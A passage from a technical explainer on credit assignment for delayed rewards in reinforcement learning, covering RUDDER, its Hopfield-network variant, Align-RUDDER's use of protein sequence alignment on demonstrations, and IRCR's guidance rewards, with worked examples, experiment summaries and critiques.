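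The remedy is weaker still on Atari, because the network receives the whole current frame as well as the difference between two consecutive frames. Anything that stays visible on the screen can then explain away the action that put it there. Arjona-Medina and colleagues attribute RUDDER's poor result on the basketball game Double Dunk to explaining away.

### Why a network with memory

A feedforward network, which has no memory, could also predict the return from the current state and action. Arjona-Medina and colleagues argue that the differences between its consecutive predictions would be too noisy to use as rewards.

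Suppose the agent has the key and walks towards the door for three steps, while its true chance of success stays at 0.6. A feedforward network makes a fresh estimate from each state, perhaps 0.55, 0.66 and 0.58, so the agent receives +0.11 and −0.08 for steps that changed nothing. An LSTM carries its memory forward, so unless it stores something new, its prediction stays roughly constant. If it stays at 0.55, both differences are zero. The prediction is still wrong by 0.05, but this error doesn't affect the rewards for these steps because it is the same at each one.

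The LSTM can also reuse stored events, which should make its errors smaller to begin with. The argument depends on the network having learned to store only relevant events. A badly trained LSTM can store irrelevant ones, each of which then produces a spurious reward.

### Three artificial tasks

Arjona-Medina and colleagues designed three small tasks, each to expose the weakness of a particular competing method. In all three, the agent uses a table of Q-values and takes a random action 20 percent of the time. RUDDER ran without safe exploration or the lessons buffer. A task generally counted as solved when a method reached 90 percent of the best possible expected return. The comparisons cover 100 trials at each delay.

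**Grid World** targets temporal difference learning. A bomb lies some distance from the agent on a 31-by-31 grid. Each step towards it brings a small penalty and each step away a small reward, but an agent that has visited the bomb receives a reward of 1,000 at the end with probability 0.5. The agent needs precise Q-values to learn that running away immediately is the worse choice. At every delay, RUDDER learned faster than Q-learning with eligibility traces, Monte Carlo, and Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates possible continuations before choosing a move.

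This is the least clear of the three results. The main text describes an LSTM and 100 trials, while the appendix describes 300 runs in which RUDDER used "the optimal reward redistribution". If the appendix is correct, the experiment shows how fast an agent learns when it is given ideal rewards, but doesn't include the learning needed to find them.

**The Choice** is a task designed to be hard for Monte Carlo methods. Only the agent's first action matters, and one of the two options carries a small bonus. The agent then moves at random between "charged" and "neutral" states. Each visit to a charged state raises the final reward after one first action and lowers it after the other. A fixed offset cancels this effect on average, so the visits add a lot of noise but no useful information about the first choice. An LSTM can learn to count the visits and assign their effect to the steps where they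 occur, which leaves the bonus at the first step.

This is the task with an adjustable delay on which Q-learning and Monte Carlo slowed down so much. The mean learning times, in episodes, were:

| Delay | RUDDER | Monte Carlo | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,520 | 10,921 | 66,141 |
| 20 | 3,814 | 22,911 | 171,572 |
| 30 | 3,667 | 41,922 | 305,894 |
| 35 | 3,850 | 50,464 | 383,422 |

RUDDER's learning time hardly changed with the delay, which is a stronger result than any single speed-up. RUDDER was about 3 times as fast as Monte Carlo at a delay of 10, 6 times at 20, 11 times at 30 and 13 times at 35. This growth is roughly linear, so it doesn't support Arjona-Medina and colleagues' claim that the advantage is exponential in the delay.

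**Trace-Back** tests reward shaping. The agent makes 20 moves on a 15-by-15 grid, but only the first two affect the reward, and the rest are random. Going up and then right gives an immediate reward of −50 and a reward of 150 at the end. Any other opening pair gives 50 immediately and nothing later. The experiment compared RUDDER with methods including Q-learning and the related method SARSA, both with eligibility traces, and three forms of reward shaping. Each form of shaping used three potentials built from RUDDER's reward redistribution.

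At a delay of 6 steps, RUDDER needed 996 episodes on average, compared with 4,036 for the best shaping method (look-back advice) and 14,720 for Q-learning. At a delay of 20, two versions of RUDDER needed 1,049 and 1,159 episodes, compared with 35,852 for the best shaping method and 186,874 for Q-learning. Again RUDDER barely slowed down. The learning times of the other two methods grew roughly with the square of the delay, although Arjona-Medina and colleagues describe the gap as exponential.

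Arjona-Medina and colleagues left Monte Carlo out of this comparison because it does not pass information backwards, which is what the task measures, but they acknowledge that it would solve the task very quickly. Trace-Back is therefore good evidence against using temporal differences to learn from a delayed reward, with or without these potentials, but it does not show that an agent needs RUDDER for this task.

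### Atari

The larger test covered 52 Atari games. The comparison agent used *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a common algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also gave this agent RUDDER's safe exploration, and they tuned the settings that both agents shared using PPO alone, so neither the exploration nor the tuning explains a gain for RUDDER. Each agent trained for 200 million frames per game, with three random seeds.

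The Atari system pays out changes in the prediction while the game is still going on, without waiting for the episode to end. It therefore needs some protection against a bad predictor. Arjona-Medina and colleagues scale all returns to lie between −10 and 10 and compute a quality score

quality = 1 − |G − g_T| / 2

with a floor at zero. The policy then learns from a weighted average of two advantages, one based on the redistributed reward and one on the original reward, with the quality score as the weight on the redistributed one. If the final prediction is off by 1, the two count equally. If it is off by 2 or more, the agent ignores the redistribution. This is a sensible safeguard, but it means that the Atari results belong to a mixture of RUDDER and plain PPO.

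Judged by average score over all of training, RUDDER learned faster on 32 games and PPO on 20. At the end of training, RUDDER had the higher score on 29 games and PPO on 21, with ties on Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. These margins are modest. If each game were a fair coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 32 to 20 would occur about one time in eight, and one at least as uneven as 29 to 21 about one time in three.

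The case for RUDDER depends more on four games that Arjona-Medina and colleagues chose because their rewards are delayed. In the table, the delay is the number of frames between the first relevant action and the reward.

| Game | Delay | PPO, training average | RUDDER, training average | PPO, final | RUDDER, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 200 | 61.5 | 179 | 56 | 192 |
| Solaris | 122 | 1,393 | 1,918 | 616 | 1,827 |
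| Venture | 150 | 738 | 885 | 820 | 1,350 |
| Seaquest | 272 | 1,105 | 2,462 | 1,616 | 4,770 |

RUDDER scored higher on all four games. Bowling is the most convincing result, because the gap is large by both measures and we can see why RUDDER did better. The points arrive only after a turn of more than 200 frames, and RUDDER moved reward back to the moves that steered the ball towards the pins. In Seaquest, where a submarine collects divers, it rewarded surfacing for oxygen. The final scores on Solaris exaggerate the difference, because much of RUDDER's threefold lead comes from PPO getting worse and finishing well below its training average.

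These scores are outdated as a measure of how well a program can play Atari, but they are still useful for comparing one agent with and without redistribution.

### What it costs and where it fails

RUDDER also scored far below PPO on some games. Its final score on Gopher was 23,367, against PPO's 102,916, and on Asteroids it scored about half as much. Arjona-Medina and colleagues traced most of the failures to the LSTM. It learned too slowly on Breakout and overfitted to the first levels of Qbert. On Hero it produced spurious rewards, and RUDDER finished with 15,068 points against PPO's 32,383.

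Spurious rewards can slow learning even when the correction term balances them. If an agent receives +2 for a meaningless jump and −2 three hundred frames later, it has to learn that the two cancel, so RUDDER has created a new delayed-reward problem.

Long episodes are also a problem. A game can last up to 108,000 frames, so Arjona-Medina and colleagues trained the LSTM on chunks of about 500 steps. The network treats the start of each chunk as the start of a new episode, and PPO's value function estimates the reward still to come when a chunk ends. RUDDER therefore cannot move a reward back past the start of its chunk. The longest delay among the four selected games is 272 frames, which fits within a chunk, so the Atari results do not show how well RUDDER handles delays of several thousand frames.

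Training a second network also takes time and helps little when rewards arrive promptly. Arjona-Medina and colleagues acknowledge that RUDDER might not be effective on such tasks.

RUDDER's most serious limit is that it can redistribute only rewards the agent has already found. On Montezuma's Revenge, which requires a long series of correct moves before the first reward, both agents finished with a score of zero. When every episode has the same return, the network has no differences in return to attribute to particular actions. Arjona-Medina and colleagues suggest filling the lessons buffer with human play. The network could then learn an expert's key actions and reward them even in an episode that later goes wrong, because the later mistakes would receive separate negative rewards.

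### Replacing the LSTM

Human demonstrations are usually scarce, and an LSTM needs many episodes. In *Modern Hopfield Networks for Sample-Efficient Return Decomposition from Demonstrations*, Widrich, Hofmarcher and colleagues (2021) still reward changes in a prediction but replace the LSTM with a *modern Hopfield network*. This is an associative memory that stores examples and, when it receives a new one, retrieves a blend of the most similar stored ones.

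In this version, the memory holds steps y_1, …, y_N from earlier episodes, each with the return G_i of the episode it came from. The predicted return for a new step u is

g(u) = Σ_i w_i G_i, with w_i proportional to exp(β m(u)·m(y_i))

where m is a learned transformation and β sets how strongly the closest matches dominate. If a new step resembles three stored steps equally well, and those came from two successful episodes and one failure, the prediction is two thirds. The redistributed reward is again the difference between consecutive predictions.

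In a memory of single steps, a step contains no information about whether the agent picked up a key earlier, unless the current observation shows it. Widrich and colleagues therefore attach a short history to each step. This history records the highest value each feature has reached so far, and a learned gate can reset it, for instance when the agent loses its keys.

They tested the idea in a corridor with nine positions, where the agent must collect one or three keys before visiting a chest. In some versions it can lose its keys on the way. The training sets contained between 8 and 512 episodes of random play, half of them successful. The score measures how often the redistributed reward favours the correct action. A score of 50 percent means right and wrong steps balance out.

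In the variant with one key that could not be lost, where the observation did not show whether the agent held it, the Hopfield version averaged 93 percent and the best LSTM version 74 percent. With three keys and a chance of losing them, the scores were 74 and 53 percent. The Hopfield version scored higher in all 16 variants of the task. When the observation already contained everything relevant, the extra history could lower the score. In one such variant, the Hopfield network scored 93 percent without the extra history and 89 percent with it.

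This is good evidence that an associative memory needs fewer episodes, at least on small problems. It is weaker evidence about final performance, since Widrich and colleagues scored the rewards but did not train an agent on them. They also averaged over training sets as small as 8 episodes, which favours a method that learns from little data.

Their second test used twenty human demonstrations from the video game Minecraft, and the player obtained a diamond in ten of them. The network's input was only the player's inventory and actions. In an episode outside its training data, the reward fell when the player used up logs and rose when planks appeared in the inventory. The pattern looks reasonable, but Widrich and colleagues judged it only by eye.

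Recent papers still use the original LSTM design. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) applies it, with only 16 hidden units, to a task modelled on the watch repairer. Its rewards are scaled changes in the LSTM's prediction, so they match the observed return only approximately. *Skill-Latent Rewards* (2026) uses RUDDER as a baseline for rewards that a language model helps to design.

*RREDCoT* (2026) departs further from RUDDER by dropping the LSTM. It applies the condition in Theorem 2 to segments of a reasoning model's written reasoning, crediting each segment with the change it makes in the expected final reward. Estimating that change by sampling many continuations after every segment would be too slow for training, so the method uses known reference answers instead.

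## Align-RUDDER: crediting progress along aligned demonstrations

On a hard task, exploration may not produce a success in a reasonable time. A person who knows the task can often record a few successful demonstrations, but these are not enough to train RUDDER's LSTM. *Align-RUDDER* (Patil, Hofmarcher et al., 2022) keeps RUDDER's idea of rewarding changes in a score, but replaces the LSTM with a technique from biology that can work with as few as two demonstrations.

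An LSTM also has trouble learning from demonstrations because nearly all of them succeed, which leaves few failures to compare them with. Random play can supply failures, but the training data then contains only very good and very bad episodes, and Patil and colleagues argue that an LSTM generalizes poorly from these extremes. Alignment avoids this problem because it needs only the successful demonstrations.

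### Sequence alignment in biology

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, using a different letter for each of the twenty kinds of amino acid. Related species often have slightly different versions of the same protein because mutations have replaced, inserted or deleted amino acids. To compare two versions, an alignment program writes one below the other and inserts gaps so that matching letters share a column. For example, it might align HEAGW with HAGW by writing the shorter string as H-AGW. Matches add points, mismatches and gaps can subtract them, and the program searches for the alignment with the highest total.

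Biologists can also align many sequences at once. Columns in which almost every species has the same letter often mark parts the protein needs. A *profile* records how common each letter is in each column, and biologists can score a new sequence against this profile to see whether it belongs to the same family.

Align-RUDDER treats successful demonstrations like related biological sequences that can be aligned. In a game where a key opens a door, for example, players take different routes, but they all pick up the key before they open the door, so these events line up across demonstrations.

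### The five steps

Align-RUDDER defines events by clustering similar state changes between consecutive steps. Each cluster is an event, such as "a log appeared in the inventory", and each demonstration becomes a short string of events. Where states are only numbered cells on a grid, the method clusters the cells themselves, counting two as similar if they are closely connected under the observed behaviour.

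When aligning demonstrations, Align-RUDDER gives matches between rarer events higher scores, because common events often match by chance and those matches are weak evidence of a shared plan. If event i makes up a fraction p_i of all events in the demonstrations, matching it with itself scores 1/p_i. An event that makes up half of all events therefore scores 2, and one that makes up a fiftieth scores 50. Matching two different events scores a constant, usually a small negative number.

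Align-RUDDER aligns the demonstrations with ClustalW, a standard program for aligning protein sequences. ClustalW first aligns every pair of demonstrations and arranges the demonstrations in a tree by similarity. It then uses the tree to combine them into one alignment. The goal is a high total score over all pairs.

**Build the profile.** The result is a *position-specific scoring matrix*, which gives each event i a score in each column c:

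score(i, c) = ln(q_ic / p_i) / λ

Here q_ic is the frequency of event i in column c, and λ is a scaling constant. An event that is as common in a column as elsewhere scores zero there.

**Redistribute the reward.** For each prefix of a new episode, the method finds the score S_t of its alignment with the profile. The reward for step t is

R_t = C (S_t − S_{t−1})

where C is the average return of the demonstrations divided by their average total score. After the last step comes the correction term, which averages zero over the demonstrations and keeps the new task return-equivalent to the old one.

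### Two demonstrations aligned by hand

Suppose the corridor game also contains a puddle. The three events are stepping in the puddle (P), taking the key (K) and opening the door (D). One player's demonstration is P P K D and another's is K P D, and both have a return of 1.

Of the seven events, three are P, two are K and two are D. A match therefore scores 7/3 ≈ 2.33 points for P and 3.5 for K or D. We subtract 1 point for a mismatch and nothing for a gap. The players stepped in the puddle on different sides of the key, so an alignment can match the two keys or a pair of puddles, but not both. Matching the keys and the doors scores 7 points, while matching the puddles and the doors scores 5.83. The first alignment scores higher only because keys are rarer than puddles, and the two would tie if every match scored the same.

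| Column | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | P | P | K | – | D |
| Demonstration 2 | – | – | K | P | D |
| Profile score of the event shown | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.25 | 0.15 | 1.25 |

In the last row, λ = 1 and q is the share of demonstrations that have the event in that column. Both demonstrations have K in column 3, and K makes up 2/7 of all events, so its score is ln(1 ÷ (2/7)) = 1.25. Each column containing P has it in half of the demonstrations, and P makes up 3/7 of all events, so its score is ln(0.5 ÷ (3/7)) = 0.15. An event absent from a column scores zero there.

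The demonstrations have total scores of 2.81 and 2.66, which average 2.74, so C = 1/2.74 = 0.365. The reward is now 0.458 each for the key and the door, and 0.056 for a step in the puddle. These rewards add up to 1.028 in the first demonstration and 0.972 in the second, so the corrections are −0.028 and +0.028.

An agent that picks up the key and then runs out of time receives 0.458 for the key and a correction of −0.458 at the end. If it drops the key and picks it up again, it receives nothing the second time, because the profile has only one column for the key.

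### Progress is not the same as expected return

Patil and colleagues justify these rewards by arguing that the Q-function of a complex task resembles a staircase, which rises whenever the agent completes a sub-task. Alignment can locate the steps, but the height it assigns to each depends on how rare an event is and how consistently the demonstrators performed it. An optimal redistribution would instead use the change in the agent's own expected return.

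In the example, suppose a beginner who has taken the key opens the door in only one of ten episodes. The expected return once the key is taken is 0.1, but the agent has already received 0.458, so the expected future reward κ is −0.358. Without redistribution, κ would have been 0.1. Alignment has therefore increased the amount of delayed reward for this agent, but it also gives the agent a strong incentive to take the key, which may be what a beginner needs most.

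The reward for an event can also depend on everything the agent did before it, because the whole prefix determines the alignment. Patil and colleagues show that such a redistribution is still optimal if its expected rewards equal the differences in Q-values, but the five steps don't ensure that they are equal.

### Tests with few demonstrations

The simplest test was a one-dimensional world in which the agent has to collect a key and open a chest within 32 steps. The researchers knew which steps mattered, so they could check whether each method rewarded them. They counted an important step as detected if its redistributed reward was above the episode's average, which is a lenient threshold. After training on 2, 5 or 10 episodes, alignment detected 96 percent of these steps on average, and the LSTM detected 46 percent. Each figure comes from ten trials with 1,000 test episodes.

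The larger tests used grids with four rooms (12 by 12 cells) and eight rooms (12 by 24). The agent has 200 steps to reach a target in the last room, its moves don't always take it where it intended, and the only reward comes at the end. A portal is the only way out of the first room, and its entrance can be in any of 20 places. A few demonstrations cannot cover all 20, so the agent cannot rely on copying the demonstrator alone.

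Align-RUDDER competed with four other methods:

- behavioural cloning (copying the demonstrated actions) followed by Q-learning
- soft Q imitation learning (SQIL), which rewards the agent for acting like the demonstrator
- deep Q-learning from demonstrations (DQfD), which keeps the demonstrations in memory while the agent practises
- RUDDER with its LSTM

All the methods started from a cloned table of Q-values. They were compared by the number of episodes an agent needed to reach 80 percent of the demonstrations' average return, over 100 trials. With 2, 5 or 10 demonstrations, Align-RUDDER needed fewer episodes than every competitor on both grids, and the largest p-value was about 10⁻⁸.

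With 50 or 100 demonstrations, Align-RUDDER had no significant advantage over cloning with Q-learning or over DQfD, probably because of the portal. If all 20 entrances are equally likely, ten demonstrations show about eight of them and fifty show about eighteen, so with fifty, cloning alone nearly solves the task. In a separate run on the four-room grid, Align-RUDDER needed 1,372 episodes with ten demonstrations and 19 with fifty. With 100 demonstrations, the LSTM version caught up on the four-room grid but was still behind on the eight-room grid.

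Part of the gap between Align-RUDDER and the LSTM version may come from the learning rule, because Align-RUDDER estimated its Q-values directly from the redistributed rewards, whereas the LSTM version used Q-learning. The key-and-chest test avoids this confound because it compares only the rewards.

### Minecraft

In the Minecraft task ObtainDiamond, an agent starts with nothing in a randomly generated world. It has to chop wood, make a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, make a stone pickaxe to mine iron, smelt the iron, make an iron pickaxe and then find a diamond. *Decoupling Planning and Control for Instructable Agents* (2026), which still uses the task, gives a limit of 18,000 frames, or 15 minutes of play. No entry in the 2019 competition on this task obtained a diamond. The competition rewarded intermediate items, but Patil and colleagues rewarded only the diamond.

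Align-RUDDER had 117 human demonstrations of the task, 67 of which ended with a diamond, and aligned the ten shortest successful ones. Clustering produced 19 events, all of them changes in the inventory. The method set a sub-goal wherever the redistributed reward exceeded a threshold, and these sub-goals divided the task into 31 sub-tasks. A separate sub-agent learned each sub-task by behavioural cloning and then trained on it with PPO. A main agent called the sub-agents in the order of the alignment but could deviate from it.

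Align-RUDDER mined a diamond in 0.1 percent of attempts, which corresponds to an average success rate of about 80 percent on each of the 31 sub-tasks. At 50 percent per sub-task, it would have succeeded less than once in two billion attempts. ForgER++, an earlier system that found its sub-goals with a hand-written rule, reached 0.067 percent with no limit on training steps, while Align-RUDDER kept to the competition's limit of 8 million.

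The alignment used ten demonstrations, but the sub-agents learned from pieces of all the available demonstrations, including those for two easier tasks, so the paper's statement that the system used "only ten demonstrations" is true only of the alignment. The experiment used redistribution mainly to choose sub-goals, since each sub-agent received its reward only on completing its sub-task. The experiment is therefore good evidence that alignment can discover a workable list of sub-goals, but it doesn't show how much step-by-step rewards help.

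### Diamond mining since Align-RUDDER

*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) removed the need for demonstrations. Its agent, DreamerV3, learns to predict the consequences of its actions and trains on imagined sequences of play. In each of ten training runs, it found diamonds within 100 million steps, about 100 days of game time. The conditions were easier in some ways: episodes lasted up to 30 minutes, blocks broke faster than normal, and the agent could learn from sparse rewards along a chain of twelve items.

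Later that year, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, which learned only from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without practicing in the game. It controlled Minecraft with mouse and keyboard and obtained a diamond in 0.7 percent of 1,000 episodes, each an hour long.

Other work gets the sub-goals from a foundation model with prior knowledge of the game. In *ARM-FM* (2025), the model writes a chain of sub-goals with rewards. In a Minecraft-like world, PPO made almost no progress when rewarded only for the diamond, but learned the whole sequence with the generated rewards.

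Language model agents now go much further. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four agents the goal of defeating the final dragon. The team had diamonds within two hours and won after 27 hours and 14 minutes. These agents write short programs and read text instead of looking at the screen.

Such programs can often locate ore hidden behind rock. *EviCraft* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps. When the tools could use only what was in the agent's line of sight or revealed by its actions, three mid-sized models reached a diamond in 32 to 40 percent of one-hour runs, and the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro did so in 72 percent. With access to hidden blocks, the mid-sized models reached one in 76 to 94 percent.

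These rates can't be compared directly with Align-RUDDER's because the controls, time limits and rewards all differ. The language models also start with facts such as the need for an iron pickaxe to mine diamonds, while Align-RUDDER had to extract such facts from recorded demonstrations.

### When the demonstrations do not share a plan

Align-RUDDER assumes that all the demonstrators followed the same underlying strategy. The experiments hardly test this assumption, because one near-optimal policy produced all the gridworld demonstrations, and Minecraft's crafting rules require every player to make tools in much the same order.

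Suppose one player takes the key and opens the door, while another fetches a ladder and climbs through a window. The two demonstrations share no events, so if gaps are free, the best alignment puts one after the other, and each of the four events earns 0.5. An agent that takes the key and then fetches the ladder collects a full point without getting in, and the correction then takes it all away. Patil and colleagues propose using ClustalW's tree to separate the strategies and aligning each group separately. This should work if each strategy has several demonstrations, but with only a few in total, a group may contain just one.

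Having too many kinds of events causes a different failure. The method works best with about 20 kinds. With hundreds, two demonstrations share few events, so a good alignment is hard to tell from a chance one. Weighting by rarity makes this worse. If two demonstrations have fifty events each, an event that occurs once in both scores 50 points, whether it matters, like taking the key, or is incidental, like startling a bird.

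Merging events into clusters reduces their number but can hide the important ones. On the four-room grid with ten demonstrations, Align-RUDDER needed 7,624 episodes with at most two clusters, 7,892 with at most five and 1,372 with at most eight. Limits of 8, 10, 12 and 15 gave identical results, presumably because the clustering never produced more than eight. The test therefore shows that having too few events slows learning, but it doesn't cover the case of too many.

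The agent may also find a better route than any demonstrator did. In the puddle example, suppose it finds an open window that always lets it in, while the key leads to success only six times in ten. The window is not in the profile, so climbing through it earns nothing until the final correction adds 1. Taking the key earns 0.458 immediately and another 0.142 on average later. An agent that maximizes total reward will prefer the window, but one that maximizes only immediate reward will keep taking the key. RUDDER would retrain its LSTM on the new successes, whereas Align-RUDDER's five steps build the profile from the demonstrations alone.

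Patil and colleagues reply that, as in RUDDER, the correction term leaves the optimal policy unchanged even when the alignment is bad. They add that if the alignment finds nothing in common, the reward arrives at the end, as it did before. But the delay that made the task hard then remains. The key-and-ladder example is worse, because the agent first has to unlearn the misleading early rewards.

The guarantee also does not strictly cover the Minecraft sub-agents, because each was rewarded only for its own sub-goal. A sub-agent that uses too much wood receives no less reward, even if a later one then has too little to make a pickaxe.

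## Iterative relative credit refinement: giving every step the episode's return

*Iterative relative credit refinement* (IRCR), which Gangwani and colleagues proposed in 2020, labels every step of an episode with the return of the whole episode. It relies on averaging over many episodes to separate the steps that matter from the ones that don't. It needs neither the network that RUDDER trains to find the steps that deserve credit nor the successful demonstrations that Align-RUDDER relies on.

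### Scoring an episode by its neighbours

The usual objective is the average return of the episodes a policy produces. IRCR replaces it with a smoothed objective, which scores an episode by the returns of past episodes that cross it. Take each step of the new episode in turn, find all past episodes that contain the same state and action, and average their returns. The smoothed score is the sum of these averages. Leaving out discounting, the objective is

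J_smooth(π) = E_π [ Σ_t r_g(s_t, a_t) ]

where

r_g(s, a) = the mean return of all past episodes that contain (s, a).

Gangwani and colleagues call r_g the *guidance reward*. It depends only on the current state and action, so the smoothed objective is an ordinary reinforcement learning objective with a reward at every step. Any standard algorithm can maximize it.

Gangwani and colleagues describe this as *uniform redistribution*. With no prior knowledge of which step mattered, the method credits all steps of an episode equally, giving each the whole return rather than a share of it. The guidance reward of a state-action pair is then the average credit it has received. Ren and colleagues, whose own method reduces to uniform redistribution in a special case, note that their version divides by the episode length T and IRCR's does not. They call the difference minor, which is true when episodes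 have equal length.

The guidance reward is closely related to a Q-value. If the only reward comes at the end, one policy produced all the data, and no state-action pair occurs twice in an episode, then the mean return of the episodes containing (s, a) is a Monte Carlo estimate of the Q-value of (s, a) in the delayed task. RUDDER's ideal reward is the change in this Q-value from one step to the next, and these changes add up to the return. IRCR instead gives the agent the Q-value itself at every step, so its rewards generally do not add up to the return.

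### From a table to a replay buffer

When there are few enough states and actions to store in a table, the program keeps a list of returns for each state-action pair. After each episode, it adds up the rewards and appends the total to the list of every pair that occurred. Q-learning then proceeds as usual, except that the reward for a pair is the mean of its list, called the guidance reward. As the policy improves, higher returns enter the lists and the guidance rewards change.

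Ten episodes of the corridor game show how credit becomes uneven. The agent takes the key in five of them and opens the door in three of those five. Each success writes a 1 into the list of every pair it contains, and each failure writes a 0. The averages are:

| Step | Episodes containing it | Successes | Guidance reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking towards the key | 10 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Taking the key | 5 | 3 | 0.6 |
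| Walking past the key | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Opening the door | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Every step in an episode receives the same return, so the average returns of two state-action pairs in that episode differ only because of the other episodes each pair occurred in. Walking towards the key happens in both successful and failed episodes, so its average is the overall success rate, while walking past the key happens only in failures.

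In a task with continuous states, such as controlling a simulated robot, the same pair hardly ever occurs twice, so nearly every list would contain a single return. IRCR therefore drops the table and stores each transition with its episode's return in the replay buffer, the store of past experience that the learner samples from. It rescales these returns so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and uses the result as the reward.

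The Q-network does the averaging. If two nearly identical transitions carry rewards of 1 and 0, training by squared error pulls the network's estimate towards the value it would have if both rewards were 0.5. The method therefore needs no second network and takes little code to add to an existing algorithm.

One reviewer of the paper by Gangwani and colleagues pointed out that this resembles an eligibility trace that never decays, since the final reward reaches every earlier step at full strength. Another was surprised that it works at all with a replay buffer, because many of the stored returns come from outdated policies. A good step early in training may have a low return only because the agent made mistakes later in the episode. Its guidance reward stays too low until the agent has taken similar steps in better episodes.

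### Experiments

Gangwani and colleagues first tested the tabular version on a 50-by-50 grid, where Q-learning did better with guidance rewards than with the delayed reward. They argue that guidance rewards don't have to be accurate everywhere. If going left is a mistake, the guidance rewards in the left half of the grid can be imprecise as long as they keep the agent from going there.

The main test used the MuJoCo locomotion tasks with episodic rewards. Soft actor-critic with guidance rewards competed with three alternatives over five random seeds:

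- plain soft actor-critic, trained on the episodic reward
- self-imitation, in which a second network rewards the agent for resembling its own best past episodes
- reward regression, in which a Transformer network learns step rewards that add up to the return

IRCR generally outperformed the competing methods, even though two of them train an extra network to produce their rewards and IRCR does not.

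The third test used a team of rovers that has to observe points of interest. A point counts only if enough rovers are close to it at the same time. The number of rovers required, called the coupling, ranged from 1 to 4. With a coupling of 4, a rover can act correctly and still earn nothing because a teammate is missing. Guidance rewards helped here too. This test combined IRCR with a learner that predicts a distribution of returns. A reviewer of the submitted version asked for results from the same learner without guidance rewards, because the gain could have come from the learner.

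The locomotion tasks suit uniform credit unusually well. A robot runs far by repeating one good stride, so nearly every step of a good episode is a good step. A reviewer made this point and asked about tasks where the important events do not repeat, such as fetching a key to open an exit. The corridor table suggests that IRCR can handle such a task in principle, but only after enough episodes for the irrelevant steps to average out.

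Later tests were less favourable. In *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Delayed Rewards*, Han, Ren and colleagues (2021) adapted IRCR to tasks that give a reward every 20 steps. The adapted version did well on Hopper, a one-legged robot, but badly on Ant, Walker2d and Reacher. They suspected that smoothing had produced misleading rewards, and concluded that IRCR is "not a safe algorithm" for delayed rewards, although they had tested an adapted version. Two of IRCR's three inventors, Yuan Zhou and Jian Peng, co-wrote the paper, so its conclusion is unlikely to reflect hostility to the method.

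*Latent Reward* (Qu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) also reported poor results for IRCR on four MuJoCo tasks with purely episodic rewards and five seeds. Its own method uses a language model to write code that reduces the robot's state to a few meaningful quantities, such as height and stability, and then fits step rewards to those quantities. Its experiments used the learning algorithm TD3, whereas the main IRCR experiments used soft actor-critic, which may explain part of the difference in results.

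### When the worse route wins

IRCR does not preserve the return of an episode, so the theorem that guarantees RUDDER leaves the optimal policies unchanged does not apply. *RREDCoT* describes return preservation with weights that divide the return among the steps and must sum to 1. IRCR gives every step a weight of 1, so its weights sum to the length of the episode. *RREDCoT* finds that several recent algorithms for training reasoning models also violate this requirement and thereby change the optimal policy.

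For example, suppose an agent can take a 2-step route with a return of 1, take a 10-step route with a return of 0.5, or fail and get 0. The two routes share no state-action pairs with each other or with failed episodes. Rescaling leaves the returns unchanged because they already range from 0 to 1.

| Route | Steps | Return | Guidance per step | Total guidance | Total if divided by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
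| Short | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Long | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 |

An agent that maximizes total guidance takes the long route, which is half as good. More experience doesn't help, because every new trip along the long route returns 0.5 again and leaves the guidance reward unchanged. Discounting makes the short route win only when γ is below about 0.72. At the common setting of 0.99, the total is 1.99 for the short route and 4.78 for the long one. Dividing each return by the length of its episode ranks the routes correctly, and in this example the totals also equal the actual returns.

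Rescaling can cause the same error in a task that rewards speed. Suppose every step gives a reward of −1, so that the short route returns −2 and the long one −10, and a failure returns −20. Without rescaling, the guidance totals would be −4 and −100, which favor the short route. After rescaling, the guidance per step is 1 on the short route and 0.56 on the long one, so the totals are 2 and 5.6, which favor the long route.

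The same problem arises in imitation learning. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) studied algorithms that reward an agent for behaving like an expert. When that reward can never be negative, it acts as a bonus for staying alive, and the agent may loop near the expert's path without finishing the task. The paper's remedy is to learn a reward for the state after an episode ends, which most algorithms implicitly set to zero, so that finishing early no longer forfeits reward. A reviewer of IRCR worried about similar loops. In the corridor game, an agent holding the key could collect guidance for every step it waits before opening the door.

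This fault can be hard to see on the locomotion benchmarks. In Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, an episode ends early if the robot falls, so a bonus for long episodes encourages the robot to stay upright. Ren and colleagues note that HalfCheetah has no early termination, so its episodes all have the same length and every policy gets the same bonus. Reacher's episodes never end early either, so length cannot explain why IRCR fails there.

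### Can repetition correct the guidance?

Gangwani and colleagues defend their method by comparing it to the *cross-entropy method*, an optimization procedure that draws candidate solutions at random, keeps the best ones, shifts its sampling towards them and repeats. In IRCR, the candidates come from past policies. The guidance rewards steer the agent towards steps that occur in good episodes, and the episodes it then produces become the next candidates. They acknowledge that they have not proved that this process converges.

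The analogy helps when episodes have equal length. Suppose action A leads to a second choice, where the right move gives a return of 1 and the wrong move 0, while action B always gives a return of 0.6 after two steps. If the agent has tried A ten times and made the right second move once, the guidance is 0.1 for A and 1 for the right move, a total of 1.1. B's total is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, so the agent prefers B even though A followed by the right move is better. Dividing by length doesn't change this, because both routes have two steps. But if the agent tries A twice more and succeeds both times, A's average rises to 3/12 = 0.25, its total becomes 1.25, and the preference reverses. The method's name refers to this kind of repeated correction, which works only if the agent keeps exploring A.

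The comparison between IRCR and the cross-entropy method fails when routes differ in length. The cross-entropy method ranks candidates by their actual scores, so it would never keep the long route ahead of the short one. IRCR's agent ranks routes by total guidance, and repeating the procedure doesn't change that ranking.

### Guidance from state-only demonstrations

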